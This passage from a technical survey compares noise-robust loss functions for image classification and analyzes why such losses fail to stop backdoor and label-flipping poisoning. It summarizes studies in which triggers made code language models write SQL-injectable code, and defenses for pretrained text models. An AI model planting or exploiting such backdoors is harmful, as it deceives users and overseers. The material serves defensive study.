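ANL = α NCE + β NNCE

NNCE sums to K − 1 over all labels, so it is symmetric, and so is ANL, but NNCE changes which samples affect training most. Ye and colleagues prove that its gradients with respect to the probabilities of the classes other than the label are larger on samples the network has learned well. Networks usually learn correctly labeled samples first, so Ye and colleagues expect this to reinforce the correct labels.

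For the cat photograph with the label "cat", the gradient of MAE with respect to the cat logit has size 0.343. If the network becomes more confident, with a logit of 10 for "cat" and 0 for every other class, this gradient shrinks to 0.0008, while the gradient of NNCE grows from 0.009 to 0.029.

Because of this persistence, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise fell while training accuracy kept rising. The usual L2 penalty on the squared weights helped little, so Ye and colleagues switched to an L1 penalty on the weights' absolute values. They chose it by experiment and acknowledge that they have no theory for why it works better.

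They also tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10. At 60% symmetric noise, NNCE alone reached 82.16% accuracy, NCE alone 63.14% and the combination 81.12%. The combination clearly helped only at 80% noise, where it reached 61.27% against 57.06% for NNCE alone. Adding an active loss to a well-designed passive one thus improves accuracy little under most symmetric noise.

Asymmetric noise caused a different problem. When 40% of trucks carry the label "automobile", the training set has too many automobiles and too few trucks, and the network's predictions become similarly unbalanced. The 2024 version by Ye and colleagues adds a penalty to ANL:

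log K + π_1 log π_1 + … + π_K log π_K

Here π_k is the average probability of class k over a training batch. The penalty is zero when all classes are equally common in the predictions and grows as the predictions become less balanced. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, it raised accuracy from 77.63% to 81.47%. The penalty relies on the true classes being about equally common, as they are in CIFAR-10.

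### Joint asymmetric loss: relaxing the symmetry

In July 2025, *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* replaced the passive part with one that need not be symmetric. It builds on the asymmetric losses of Zhou and colleagues, which are unrelated to asymmetric noise. A loss is asymmetric if, whenever one label is more common than every other, the prediction with the lowest expected loss puts all its probability on that label. Such a loss tolerates noise as long as the correct label is the most common one for every input.

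The new passive loss is asymmetric mean square error (AMSE). It is squared error with the target for the labeled class raised from 1 to a constant a:

AMSE = ((a − p_y)² + the sum of p_k² over all other classes) / K

JAL = α NCE + β AMSE

Ordinary squared error (a = 1) does not meet the condition, and a has to be larger when the labels are noisier. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the correct label appears 20% of the time and each wrong label 8.9%, a ratio of 2.25. The paper's theorem requires this ratio to be at least (a + 9)/(a − 1), so a must be at least 9. At 40% noise the ratio is 13.5, and a ≥ 1.8 is enough. The experiments used a = 30 for CIFAR-10 and a = 20 for CIFAR-100.

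The change is smaller than the name suggests. Multiplying out the square gives

AMSE = (2a/K)(1 − p_y) + (p_1² + … + p_K²)/K + a constant

The first term is a multiple of MAE. The second does not depend on the label and mildly penalizes confident predictions. For CIFAR-10, AMSE is 6(1 − p_y), or three times MAE, plus a term that never exceeds 0.1. For CIFAR-100, its first term is 0.4(1 − p_y), the same as RCE's contribution to APL with the 2020 weights.

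On the human labels for CIFAR-100, JAL still reached 59.54% accuracy, against 54.27% for NCE+RCE. The gain must come from the smaller weight on NCE (5 instead of 10), the confidence term or other training settings. The ablations in *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* are all on CIFAR-10 and do not show which of these is responsible.

The last-epoch CIFAR-10 accuracies in the table, given in percent, show what each loss in the pair contributes. AGCE, Zhou and colleagues' shifted version of GCE, is an active loss that is asymmetric in the new sense.

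| Loss | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 20% asymmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | 69.37 | 41.20 | 72.20 | 65.33 |
| MAE | 82.03 | 44.45 | 77.20 | 57.86 |
| NCE+RCE | 85.89 | 54.99 | 88.62 | 77.94 |
| AGCE+MAE | 85.25 | 44.61 | 78.28 | 57.80 |
| AMSE | 87.54 | 64.97 | 83.88 | 58.07 |
| JAL | 87.53 | 65.43 | 89.11 | 79.54 |

Under symmetric noise, AMSE alone does as well as AMSE with NCE, much as NNCE did at most noise rates. Under 40% asymmetric noise, adding NCE raises AMSE's accuracy by more than 21 points. Adding AGCE to MAE does not produce a similar gain, even though that combination also pairs an active loss with a passive one. So the benefit under asymmetric noise seems to depend on NCE in particular, and the theory behind APL does not explain why.

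## How far these losses limit memorization in practice

The noise-tolerance theorems say little about which loss will do best in an actual training run, but the gradients explain a good deal. Each label produces a gradient on its own logit. For most of these losses its size depends only on the label probability, written p here:

- cross entropy: 1 − p
- half of MAE: p(1 − p)
- GCE: p^q(1 − p)
- SCE: α(1 − p) + βC p(1 − p), where C = −A

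The table shows these at four label probabilities. It also includes NCE+RCE with both weights set to 1. Because the NCE gradient also depends on the probabilities of the other classes, the NCE+RCE values assume ten classes and an equal split of the remaining probability.

| Loss | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Ratio of 0.01 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 1.98 |
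| Half of MAE | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.04 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.180 | 0.308 | 0.093 | 0.13 |
| SCE, CIFAR-10 weights | 0.139 | 0.450 | 1.050 | 0.370 | 0.13 |
| SCE, CIFAR-100 weights | 5.944 | 5.436 | 3.100 | 0.636 | 1.92 |
| NCE+RCE | 0.073 | 0.399 | 1.023 | 0.363 | 0.07 |

Scaling a loss has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, so gradients are best compared within a row. Under cross entropy, an implausible label (p = 0.01) produces twice the gradient of a half-learned one (p = 0.5). Under GCE, it produces about an eighth of the half-learned label's gradient, and under NCE+RCE about a fourteenth.

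### Memorization and underfitting as one trade-off

When a cat image is mislabeled "ship", a network that has learned to recognize cats gives that label a probability of about 0.01. An untrained network with a hundred classes also gives each correct label a probability of about 0.01. A loss that depends only on p, the probability the network gives the training label, treats the two cases alike, so whatever slows the memorization of wrong labels also slows the learning of correct ones.

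A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose that only the labeled logit moves, at a rate equal to its gradient. The log-odds of the label, log(p/(1 − p)), then rise at the same rate, and the time needed to bring p up to 0.5 is the integral of 1/(p(1 − p) × gradient). In arbitrary units, the times are:

| Starting label probability | CE | GCE, q = 0.7 | Half of MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (any label, untrained network, ten classes) | 3.1 | 8.4 | 13.3 |
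| 0.01 (any label, untrained network, a hundred classes) | 5.6 | 38.9 | 108.2 |

With ten classes, a network takes 2.7 times as long to learn a new label with GCE as with cross entropy, and 4.3 times as long with MAE. With a hundred classes, the factors are 7 and 19, which is why underfitting gets so much worse on CIFAR-100. The second row also applies to the cat labeled "ship" in a ten-class network, so GCE makes memorizing that label take 7 times as long but doesn't prevent it.

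The delay favors correct labels only because samples in a real network share weights. Training on one correctly labeled cat image helps the network fit the thousands of others, while training on one of the scattered wrong labels does not help it fit the rest.

Wang, Wen and colleagues, in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Complementary Loss Functions* (2021), showed the trade-off between overfitting and underfitting on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. Their residual network began to overfit at about epoch 30 with cross entropy and underfitted severely with NCE and MAE. They then varied the exponent that separates cross entropy from MAE in the gradient in nine steps, training for up to 600 epochs. The network overfitted more at settings closer to cross entropy and underfitted more at settings closer to MAE.

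### Late overfitting

*Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* plots how the distribution of label probabilities over the training set changes during training on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. Under cross entropy, the network fits the correct labels early and then gradually fits the wrong ones. Under JAL, it keeps fitting mainly the correct labels until the end.

Some robust losses resist memorization for less time. In July 2026, Hu and Ma published accuracy curves for GCE and NCE+AUL on CIFAR-100 under five kinds of label noise. (AUL is the asymmetric unhinged loss, from the family Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2021.) Accuracy rose quickly with both losses, then stalled or declined under several of the noise settings. Hu and Ma attribute this to the network gradually fitting wrong labels. That explains a decline well, but a plateau could also mean that the network has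 learned all it can. By the end of training with 60% symmetric noise, NCE+AUL reached 38.89% accuracy, compared with 46.96% for NCE+RCE. With 40% asymmetric noise, it finished at 38.81%, below the 41.81% of plain cross entropy.

Hu and Ma suspect that samples from one true class share features when the network overfits them, even if their wrong labels differ. If so, raising the probability of one wrong class would also raise the probabilities of other irrelevant classes. Their loss therefore includes a term that compares the labeled class y with each other class i through the ratio p_y/(p_y + p_i). For a wrong label with p_y = 0.014, this ratio drops from 0.93 to 0.50 when p_i rises from 0.001 to 0.014, so the term penalizes the network for raising other classes along with the wrong label. Another term raises the probability of the labeled class and lowers the rest without such comparisons.

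This loss has two versions, BEF and BQF, named after the exponential and quadratic functions they start from. On the human labels for both CIFAR datasets, a balanced mix of the two terms beat either term alone. This result supports the design but does not directly test the shared-features hypothesis.

### Accuracy in current comparisons

Hu and Ma's tables are among the most recent that cover all the main losses. They used an 8-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100, with three runs per setting. The figures are test accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation between runs. For CIFAR-10:

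| Loss | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric | 40% input-dependent | Human labels (noisiest set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 58.07 ± 0.19 | 19.19 ± 0.16 | 73.56 ± 0.40 | 57.92 ± 0.49 | 61.82 ± 0.24 |
| GCE | 82.31 ± 0.63 | 26.31 ± 0.54 | 72.77 ± 0.27 | 79.91 ± 0.74 | 75.34 ± 0.27 |
| SCE | 79.39 ± 0.05 | 27.59 ± 0.72 | 73.99 ± 0.37 | 74.68 ± 0.54 | 73.66 ± 0.23 |
| NCE+RCE | 85.92 ± 0.12 | 54.32 ± 1.26 | 78.03 ± 0.51 | 85.05 ± 0.27 | 79.78 ± 0.65 |
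| ANL | 87.04 ± 0.16 | 60.37 ± 3.91 | 77.94 ± 0.21 | 86.07 ± 0.46 | 80.26 ± 0.16 |
| JAL | 87.07 ± 0.17 | 64.14 ± 2.00 | 79.73 ± 0.44 | 86.52 ± 0.11 | 81.16 ± 0.20 |
| BQF | 87.64 ± 0.12 | 64.68 ± 2.05 | 81.10 ± 0.14 | 86.72 ± 0.09 | 81.76 ± 0.15 |

And for CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the human labels are wrong:

| Loss | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric | 40% input-dependent | Human labels |
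|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 40.01 ± 1.53 | 7.77 ± 0.15 | 41.81 ± 0.31 | 41.94 ± 0.69 | 49.68 ± 0.17 |
| GCE | 57.48 ± 0.64 | 20.81 ± 0.14 | 41.90 ± 1.15 | 57.96 ± 0.82 | 51.56 ± 0.25 |
| SCE | 38.75 ± 0.57 | 7.90 ± 0.14 | 41.64 ± 0.74 | 39.66 ± 1.49 | 48.50 ± 0.35 |
| NCE+RCE | 58.12 ± 0.29 | 25.57 ± 0.37 | 42.13 ± 0.77 | 57.27 ± 0.79 | 55.06 ± 0.34 |
| ANL | 61.81 ± 0.66 | 28.31 ± 0.46 | 45.53 ± 0.61 | 61.26 ± 0.97 | 56.78 ± 0.48 |
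| JAL | 64.35 ± 0.70 | 22.89 ± 1.45 | 56.72 ± 0.93 | 63.64 ± 0.16 | 59.33 ± 0.17 |
| BQF | 64.60 ± 0.22 | 29.83 ± 1.06 | 60.32 ± 0.28 | 64.05 ± 0.30 | 59.81 ± 0.19 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so it is safest to ignore gaps smaller than about twice the larger standard deviation. By that rule, the robust losses beat cross entropy in most columns, often by 15 points or more. The exceptions are SCE on CIFAR-100, where it never beats cross entropy, and 40% asymmetric noise. On CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise, cross entropy, GCE, SCE and NCE+RCE are indistinguishable, and only the newer losses do clearly better.

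The ranking among the newer losses is much less certain. JAL and BQF tie on CIFAR-100 at 40% symmetric noise, and the gaps between ANL, JAL and BQF on CIFAR-10 at 80% are within the spread. BQF leads most clearly under asymmetric noise, by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, BQF matches cross entropy, with 71.46% against 71.44%, while GCE reaches only 64.58%.

Accuracy varies far more between laboratories than between runs. Five groups have trained an 8-layer network with GCE on CIFAR-10 at 80% symmetric noise. Hu and Ma report 26.31%, Ma and colleagues 29.08%, *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* 36.50%, Lemire Paquin and colleagues 39.88%, and *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* 46.61%. None of the four recent papers reports a spread across runs above 2.3 points. The last paper listed also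 gives the same GCE accuracy and spread for clean labels as for 20% noise, which looks like a copying error, so its GCE results should be treated with some caution.

The learning-rate schedule alone can matter more than the loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained with GCE on CIFAR-100 at 80% symmetric noise and reached 21.46% accuracy when they lowered the learning rate gradually, but 38.46% when they kept it constant and then trained briefly at a tenth of that rate. The second result is higher than that of any loss in Hu and Ma's table at this noise rate, including losses published eight years after GCE. Cross entropy improved too, from 14.74% to 21.70%. A large learning rate probably keeps the network from settling on weights that fit individual samples, and the short final phase leaves it little time to do so.

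### Human and web labels

The benefit of these losses depends on the type of label error. Across four columns of the CIFAR-100 table with roughly the same share of wrong labels, BQF gains 25 points over cross entropy under symmetric noise, 22 under input-dependent noise and 19 under asymmetric noise, but only 10 on human labels. GCE's gain falls from 17 points under symmetric noise to 2 on human labels.

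As with asymmetric noise, the network probably assigns substantial probability p to many of the wrong labels, because people tend to confuse classes that look alike. At p = 0.3, the GCE gradient is already 0.30, almost the same as at p = 0.5. Human errors also do less damage even without a robust loss, since cross entropy scores about 10 points higher on the human labels than under symmetric noise.

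The human-label results come from fewer independent sources than there are papers reporting them. Lemire Paquin and colleagues list exactly the same accuracies and spreads for NCE+RCE and ANL as *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, so those rows count as one experiment. Hu and Ma's figures differ from these by less than a point. The best CIFAR-100 results are also close across papers, with 59.41% for α-MAE, 59.54% for JAL in its original paper and 59.81% for BQF.

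A robust loss helps less when the annotators' labels are more accurate. On the CIFAR-10 version that combines three workers' labels for each image, cross entropy reaches 85.14% accuracy. BQF reaches 89.82%, close to the 90.44% that cross entropy achieves with clean labels.

Three papers report results for a ResNet-50 trained on the 50-class subset of WebVision, whose labels come from the web. The table gives percent accuracy on WebVision's own validation images.

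| Experiment | CE | GCE | NCE+RCE | JAL | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* | 66.28 | 61.84 | 66.96 | 69.84 | JAL, 69.84 |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues | 61.20 | 59.44 | 64.92 | – | SGCE, 74.04 |
| Hu and Ma | 65.48 | 69.92 | 69.20 | 67.76 | BEF, 72.16 |

GCE is worse than cross entropy in two of the experiments and about four points better in the third. In every row, the best loss is one the paper itself introduces. SGCE's lead may be partly due to its constant-then-drop learning-rate schedule. None of the papers reports the spread between runs for these results, so small gaps are weak evidence that one loss is better. The range is narrower still in Hu and Ma's experiments on Clothing-1M, from 67.95% for cross entropy to 69.97% for BEF.

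### Choosing the settings without clean labels

Most of these results depend on settings chosen separately for each dataset. JAL, for example, was trained with a different combination of its three settings on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, WebVision and Clothing-1M. Hu and Ma first used largely the same settings for all noise types, then tuned them for each type. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, this tuning raised BEF's accuracy from 80.73% to 84.02%, a gain more than three times its original lead over JAL. But tuning for a noise type requires knowing which type is present.

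Loss weights recommended for one training setup can fail badly in another. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* used the recommended weights for each loss but trained with Adam, while the recommendations were based on a different optimizer. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, GCE still reached 58.99% accuracy, but NCE+RCE fell to 36.45%, below cross entropy at 40.72%. At 60% noise, NCE+MAE averaged 15.21% with a standard deviation of 24.61 points. Two runs at chance level and one near 44% would produce those figures.

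One remedy is to hold out part of the noisy training set and pick the settings with the best accuracy on it. This is sound in principle under symmetric noise, because the error rate is a symmetric loss, so the noise does not change the ranking of classifiers.

Noise in the held-out labels shrinks the measured differences, though. With ten classes and 40% noise, a true gap of 10 points appears as 5.6, and at 80% noise as 1.1. On 5,000 held-out images, chance alone moves a measured accuracy by roughly half a point to a point, which would hide many of the gaps between the newer losses. With asymmetric noise there is no such guarantee, because a classifier that has learned to label trucks "automobile" is marked correct whenever the held-out label contains the same error.

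Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned their hyperparameters once, on a tenth of the training data at 80% symmetric noise, and reused them for every other noise rate and type. Users then don't need to know the noise rate, but the chosen values may work poorly at lower rates. On CIFAR-10, their GCE results are 14 points better than Hu and Ma's at 80% noise but 8 points worse at 40%.

Another approach is to let training choose the setting. The fractional classification loss, which the 2025 paper of that name introduced, has a single parameter μ:

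FCL = (−log p_y)^(1 − μ)/Γ(2 − μ) + MAE

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. At μ = 0 the loss is cross entropy plus MAE, and at μ = 1 it is MAE plus a constant. μ stays fixed for the first five epochs, after which gradient descent adjusts it once per epoch. At μ = 0.5, samples with a label probability below about 0.35 push μ up, toward MAE, and the others push it down. The weights of SCE or APL could not be learned this way, because gradient descent would drive them toward minus infinity to lower the loss.

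On CIFAR-10, μ ended near 1 at 60% and 80% symmetric noise and moved toward 0 on clean labels. When μ started at 0 or 0.25, it rose too slowly to protect the network at 60% noise. At 80% noise, FCL reached 57.32% accuracy, compared with 45.29% for NCE+RCE in the same experiments. On CIFAR-100 at 40% noise, FCL only roughly matched GCE (59.15% and 58.99%), and under asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than NCE+RCE. Training with FCL took about 1.37 times as long as training with cross entropy.

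In *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness*, Ding, Shu and colleagues (2023) argue that using a single setting for the whole dataset is a limitation, because a value of q that suppresses wrong labels also weakens the right ones. They train a small auxiliary network alongside the classifier to predict a separate setting for each sample. They then reuse this network on new datasets without further tuning and report better results than conventional tuning gives. This transfer is attractive for someone without clean labels, provided the new dataset's errors resemble those the auxiliary network was trained on.

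### Combining a robust loss with sample selection

If a loss that depends only on p cannot separate wrong labels from unlearned right ones, additional information might. Zhang and Sabuncu already combined GCE with pruning in 2018. Wang, Wen and colleagues went further and used a different loss for each part of the data:

1. Train with cross entropy on all the noisy labels for a warm-up period.
2. Average the network's predictions for each sample over several recent epochs, and take the most probable class as a new label, called a pseudo-label.
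3. Measure the uncertainty of each averaged prediction by its entropy, which is low when one class has most of the probability.
4. Train with cross entropy on the pseudo-labels of the most certain samples and, at the same time, with a robust loss on the original labels of the most uncertain ones.

On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, dropping the 30% of samples with the highest entropy left a set in which only 14% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. A model can learn quickly from such a set using cross entropy, without much harm. It trains on the difficult samples, whose original labels may still be useful, with the loss that slows memorization. Using a different loss for each group avoids much of the trade-off, and Wang and colleagues report that this method beat other loss functions by considerable margins.

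It also adds settings, including the warm-up length, the number of epochs to average, the two shares of samples and the weight of the robust loss. The filter depends on wrong predictions also being uncertain. That is reasonable to expect of scattered errors, but a network that has learned a consistent mistake can stay confident in it across epochs, and an entropy filter would then keep the mistake.

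## Why a robust loss alone does not stop a backdoor

Every altered image in a backdoor attack contains the trigger, and in a poison-label attack they all have the same wrong label. Robust losses slow the learning of labels to which the network assigns low probability, so their effect on a backdoor depends on when the network learns the trigger. At the poisoning rates common in image experiments, the network usually learns it within a few epochs, and a robust loss then gives the attacker's label as much weight as a correct one.

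### What the guarantees allow

The noise-tolerance theorems do not cover a cat photograph with the attacker's patch on it, because the training label for such images is always "ship". Cross entropy, MAE, GCE, SCE and active passive loss all reach their minimum on that image when the network gives "ship" a probability of one. With unlimited data and a fully flexible network, all five would therefore produce the backdoor, and they can differ only in the path training takes.

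Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise*, prove a bound that assumes nothing about the noise. It limits how far a classifier's error rate can exceed the lowest possible one. The limit is the share of inputs that fail at least one of two conditions:

- The most common training label for the input is also its most probable true class.
- The classifier gives that label a probability above one half.

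Triggered images from other classes always fail the first condition. If they make up 5% of the data, the bound is at least 5%, so it allows a network that misclassifies every triggered image and nothing else. That network would have perfect benign accuracy and an ASR of 100%.

### One triggered image through training

At the start of training with ten classes, the GCE factor p_y^q is about 0.20 at q = 0.7 for both clean and triggered images. How the factor changes after that depends on whether the network learns to recognize the patch or the cats first.

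If the model learns the patch first, the probability it gives the attacker's label on the triggered cat image rises from 0.10 to, say, 0.99, and the GCE factor also rises to 0.99. A correctly labeled cat image with a label probability of 0.78 has a factor of only 0.84. The attacker's label was never less probable than the correct labels, so GCE never discounted it relative to them.

If the network learns cats first, the probability of "ship" falls to about 0.014, and GCE shrinks the gradient on the ship logit to −0.050. This reduction protects against scattered wrong labels, but the poisoned images share a patch, so their gradients add up. At a 5% poisoning rate, 2,500 images contribute about 124, as much as 400 clean images with a label probability of 0.5. With 100 poisoned images, the total is only 5, equivalent to 16 such clean images. A robust loss should therefore work best when there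 are few poisoned samples and the network learns the backdoor late.

### How early networks learn a trigger

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a small residual network with cross entropy, and tracked the average loss on clean and triggered images separately. The loss fell faster on triggered images for all nine attacks. For six of them, including BadNets and Blended, it was almost zero after two epochs.

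The loss fell faster for stronger attacks and for higher poisoning rates. Feature collision, one of the three slower attacks, also had the lowest success rate of the nine, at 88.52%. Li, Koren and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this pattern, because a trigger that is hard to learn needs more poisoned samples to work. However, they ran the attacks without data augmentation because it weakens the triggers, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary training. The curves are also averages, and some triggered images kept a high loss.

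A low poisoning rate doesn't make an attack harmless. Four of the six attacks tested at different rates still succeeded almost every time at 0.5%, which is 250 images.

### Tests of robust losses on poisoned data

Li, Xia and colleagues trained networks with cross entropy, GCE and their own dynamics-aware loss (DAL) on data with 100 poisoned images, a rate of 0.2%. DAL is GCE with an exponent that rises during training from below 1 to 1.5, plus a term, added late in training, that rewards confidence in the network's own top class. They tested one local trigger and one global trigger. The table gives the ASR in percent.

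| Dataset | Trigger | CE | GCE | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 99.91 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Global | 68.16 | 38.55 | 29.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | Local | 96.07 | 98.84 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | Global | 49.36 | 29.45 | 16.95 |

GCE almost eliminated the local-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10 but did nothing against it on CIFAR-100. Two differences between the datasets may explain this. A hundred images are 2% of a class in CIFAR-10 but 20% in CIFAR-100, so the trigger is a much stronger signal for the target label in CIFAR-100. The best q in the label-noise experiments was also lower for CIFAR-100, at 0.7 compared with 0.9 for CIFAR-10.

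DAL's success on CIFAR-100 suggests that the network learned this trigger late and that GCE only delayed the learning. At a label probability of 0.014, the gradient is 30 times smaller with an exponent of 1.5 than with an exponent of 0.7. At a 10% poisoning rate, DAL would lose most of this advantage if the network learns the trigger in the first two epochs, while DAL's exponent is still low.

The best results for a robust loss alone come from language models that write code. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five pretrained models on three poisoned datasets. The trigger made the model write code open to SQL injection, a way of breaking into databases, in two of the datasets and insert an infinite loop in the third. With GCE, the ASR was zero in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and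 dataset and 0.61% in another. The other three all involved CodeGen, where GCE reduced the ASR from 90–98% to 3–29%.

These models learned the trigger late. The quality of their ordinary output stayed flat from the start of fine-tuning, while the ASR stayed low until a certain point, then rose. A pretrained model already handles much of the main task, so it gives the malicious code a low probability at first, and GCE can discount that code before the model learns the trigger. The datasets were also small. The two code-generation sets had 1,600 training samples each, so 5% poisoning meant only 80 poisoned samples per set.

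GCE sometimes reduced the models' performance on their intended task. On one dataset, CodeT5's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference code, fell from 74.72 to 56.95, though the score of a later version of the model hardly changed. Yang and colleagues propose a loss that keeps the gradient bounded by gradually blending the prediction with the given label. It reduced the ASR to zero in all 15 combinations, with a BLEU score of 71.66 in the case where GCE did worst.

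A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether the network will learn the trigger early or late. For a related reason, *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses separate components against weak and strong backdoors. Every older defense in its comparison left an attack success rate above 60% on at least one of three attacks.

### Generalized cross entropy as a shortcut detector

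Some researchers use GCE to make a network learn a misleading pattern faster. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) studies shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In one dataset, the color of a handwritten digit almost always matched the digit. A network trained to recognize digits when 99% of the images followed this rule reached 50.34% accuracy on test images with unrelated colors, compared with 96.41% when the training data did not contain the rule. When the task was to recognize colors instead, the same correlation barely affected accuracy, which was 99.97% with it and 100% without it. The network relied on the correlated feature only when it was easier to learn than the intended one.

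When the shortcut was the easier feature, the loss on images that followed it quickly fell to zero. The loss on the exceptions first rose, and came down only afterward. Nam and colleagues use this difference to train two networks at the same time:

1. The first network trains with GCE. The factor p_y^q emphasizes samples that it already classifies well, so it relies more and more on the shortcut.
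2. The second network trains with cross entropy, with each sample weighted by the first network's cross entropy divided by the sum of both networks' cross entropies.

If the first network gives an image's label a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.5, the image's weight is 0.01. For an image that breaks the color rule, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.3, the weight is 0.71. The second network therefore learns mostly from images whose labels the shortcut doesn't predict. When 99.5% of the digits followed the color rule, this weighting raised accuracy from 35.34% to 63.39%.

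GCE discounts the exceptions in this dataset even though their labels are correct, because the model assigns low probability to a label that contradicts a learned shortcut, just as it does to a wrong label. On poisoned data, the model can learn the trigger as a shortcut.

*Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a backdoor defense for pretrained language models. They found that the lowest layers of these models contain enough information to recognize a trigger, such as the inserted word "bb", but too little to judge whether a film review is positive. They attach a small classifier, the honeypot, to the first layer and train it with GCE at q = 0.5. After a warm-up, the main classifier ignores samples on which the honeypot's loss is less than a tenth of its recent average.

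When 5% of the film reviews were poisoned, all four attacks succeeded 100% of the time against an undefended model. The honeypot reduced the success rate to 6.56% for an inserted word and 7.71% for an inserted sentence. The other two attacks, which changed the text's style or grammar, still succeeded 20.87% and 22.90% of the time. Accuracy fell by about one or two percentage points.

Tang and colleagues also varied q from 0.1 to 0.7. A higher q made the honeypot learn the triggered samples faster and raised its loss on clean ones. For the same label probability, a GCE gradient is never larger than a cross-entropy gradient, so the honeypot probably learned the triggered samples faster because the clean samples competed less. Moving toward the robust end of the GCE family thus helped the backdoor. Very high values of q made training unstable.

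In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested SCE inside a similar defense, in which a shallow model learns the trigger and a main model trains on what the shallow model leaves unexplained. They compared SCE with three other techniques against wrong labels, adding one at a time, across three text datasets and four attacks. SCE raised accuracy on clean text in 11 of the 12 cases, but it also raised the ASR in nine. The average ASR was 12.8% without any added technique and 14.7% with SCE. The other three techniques lowered it to between 8.5% and 9.6%.

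### When low loss marks poison and when high loss does

To filter by loss, a defender must know whether poisoned images have high or low loss, and that depends on how the network learned its features. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of training on poisoned CIFAR-10. In ordinary end-to-end training, which uses the labels to train both the features and the final classifier, the poisoned images formed their own cluster. They then trained the features without labels using SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to match two altered versions of the same photograph. With these features, the poisoned images lay close to images of their true class.

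They give two reasons for the difference. SimCLR crops and distorts images heavily, which damages the trigger, and without labels nothing connects the trigger to the target class. If they then freeze these features and train only the last layers on the labels, the triggered cat looks like any other cat, so its label, "ship", is an ordinary wrong label again.

The table shows the reversal with the label probabilities used above, assuming that the model has already learned the trigger through end-to-end training and gives "ship" a probability of 0.99.

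| Sample | CE, end-to-end | GCE, end-to-end | CE, label-free features | GCE, label-free features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labeled "cat" | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Cat mislabeled "ship" | 4.25 | 1.36 | 4.25 | 1.36 |
| Cat with patch, labeled "ship" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.25 | 1.36 |

Replacing cross entropy with GCE doesn't change the order within either half of the table. Only the change of features moves the poisoned image from the lowest loss to the highest. In the experiment that Turner, Tsipras and Mądry reported in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, a classifier trained on clean images tended to give poisoned ones a high loss for the same reason, since it had never learned the trigger.

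Two defenses use almost the same score in opposite ways. Huang and colleagues start from features learned without labels and trust the samples with the lowest SCE. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, start from a network trained end to end and treat the half of the samples with the lowest RCE as suspect, then refine this split in later steps. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned by the Blended attack, most poisoned samples had a low RCE after ordinary training, but some clean samples scored just as low.

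The reversal does not apply to clean-label attacks. The poisoned samples' labels match their true class, so their loss should be low with either kind of features, and a filter that removes high-loss samples would probably not remove them. Label-free features can still help, but only by keeping the network from learning the trigger.

### Flipped labels without a trigger

An attacker can also change labels but not the images, either to lower overall accuracy or to make the network confuse two classes. How far the theorems apply depends on how the attacker chooses the labels.

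Random flips spread evenly over the classes are symmetric noise. If the attacker instead relabels randomly chosen cats as dogs, the noise is asymmetric, and "cat" remains the most common label for cats until more than half have been changed. In CIFAR-10, changing more than half takes just over 2,500 flips, or 5% of the training set. Once "dog" is the most common label, a robust loss makes the model more confident in the wrong answer than cross entropy does. With 55% of cats labeled "dog", the best prediction for a cat gives "dog" a probability of 55% under cross entropy, 66% under GCE at q = 0.7 and 100% under MAE.

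An attacker who chooses images by their content needs to change fewer labels. Suppose 5% of the cats are white and the attacker relabels all 250 of them as dogs. The noise rate is then 100% for white cats, so white fur works like a trigger that was already in the data, and no loss discussed here has a guarantee for those images. The bound by Li, Xia and colleagues still applies to the dataset as a whole, because these images add only half a percentage point to its noise rate. If the relabeled images have nothing in common, the network has to memorize them one at a time, which robust losses do delay.

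The closest tests use artificial noise. Li, Xia and colleagues measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Training labels | CE | GCE | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric noise | 83.30 | 90.68 | 90.95 |
| 40% asymmetric noise | 74.98 | 58.79 | 73.34 |
| 40% input-dependent noise | 61.40 | 81.21 | 85.04 |

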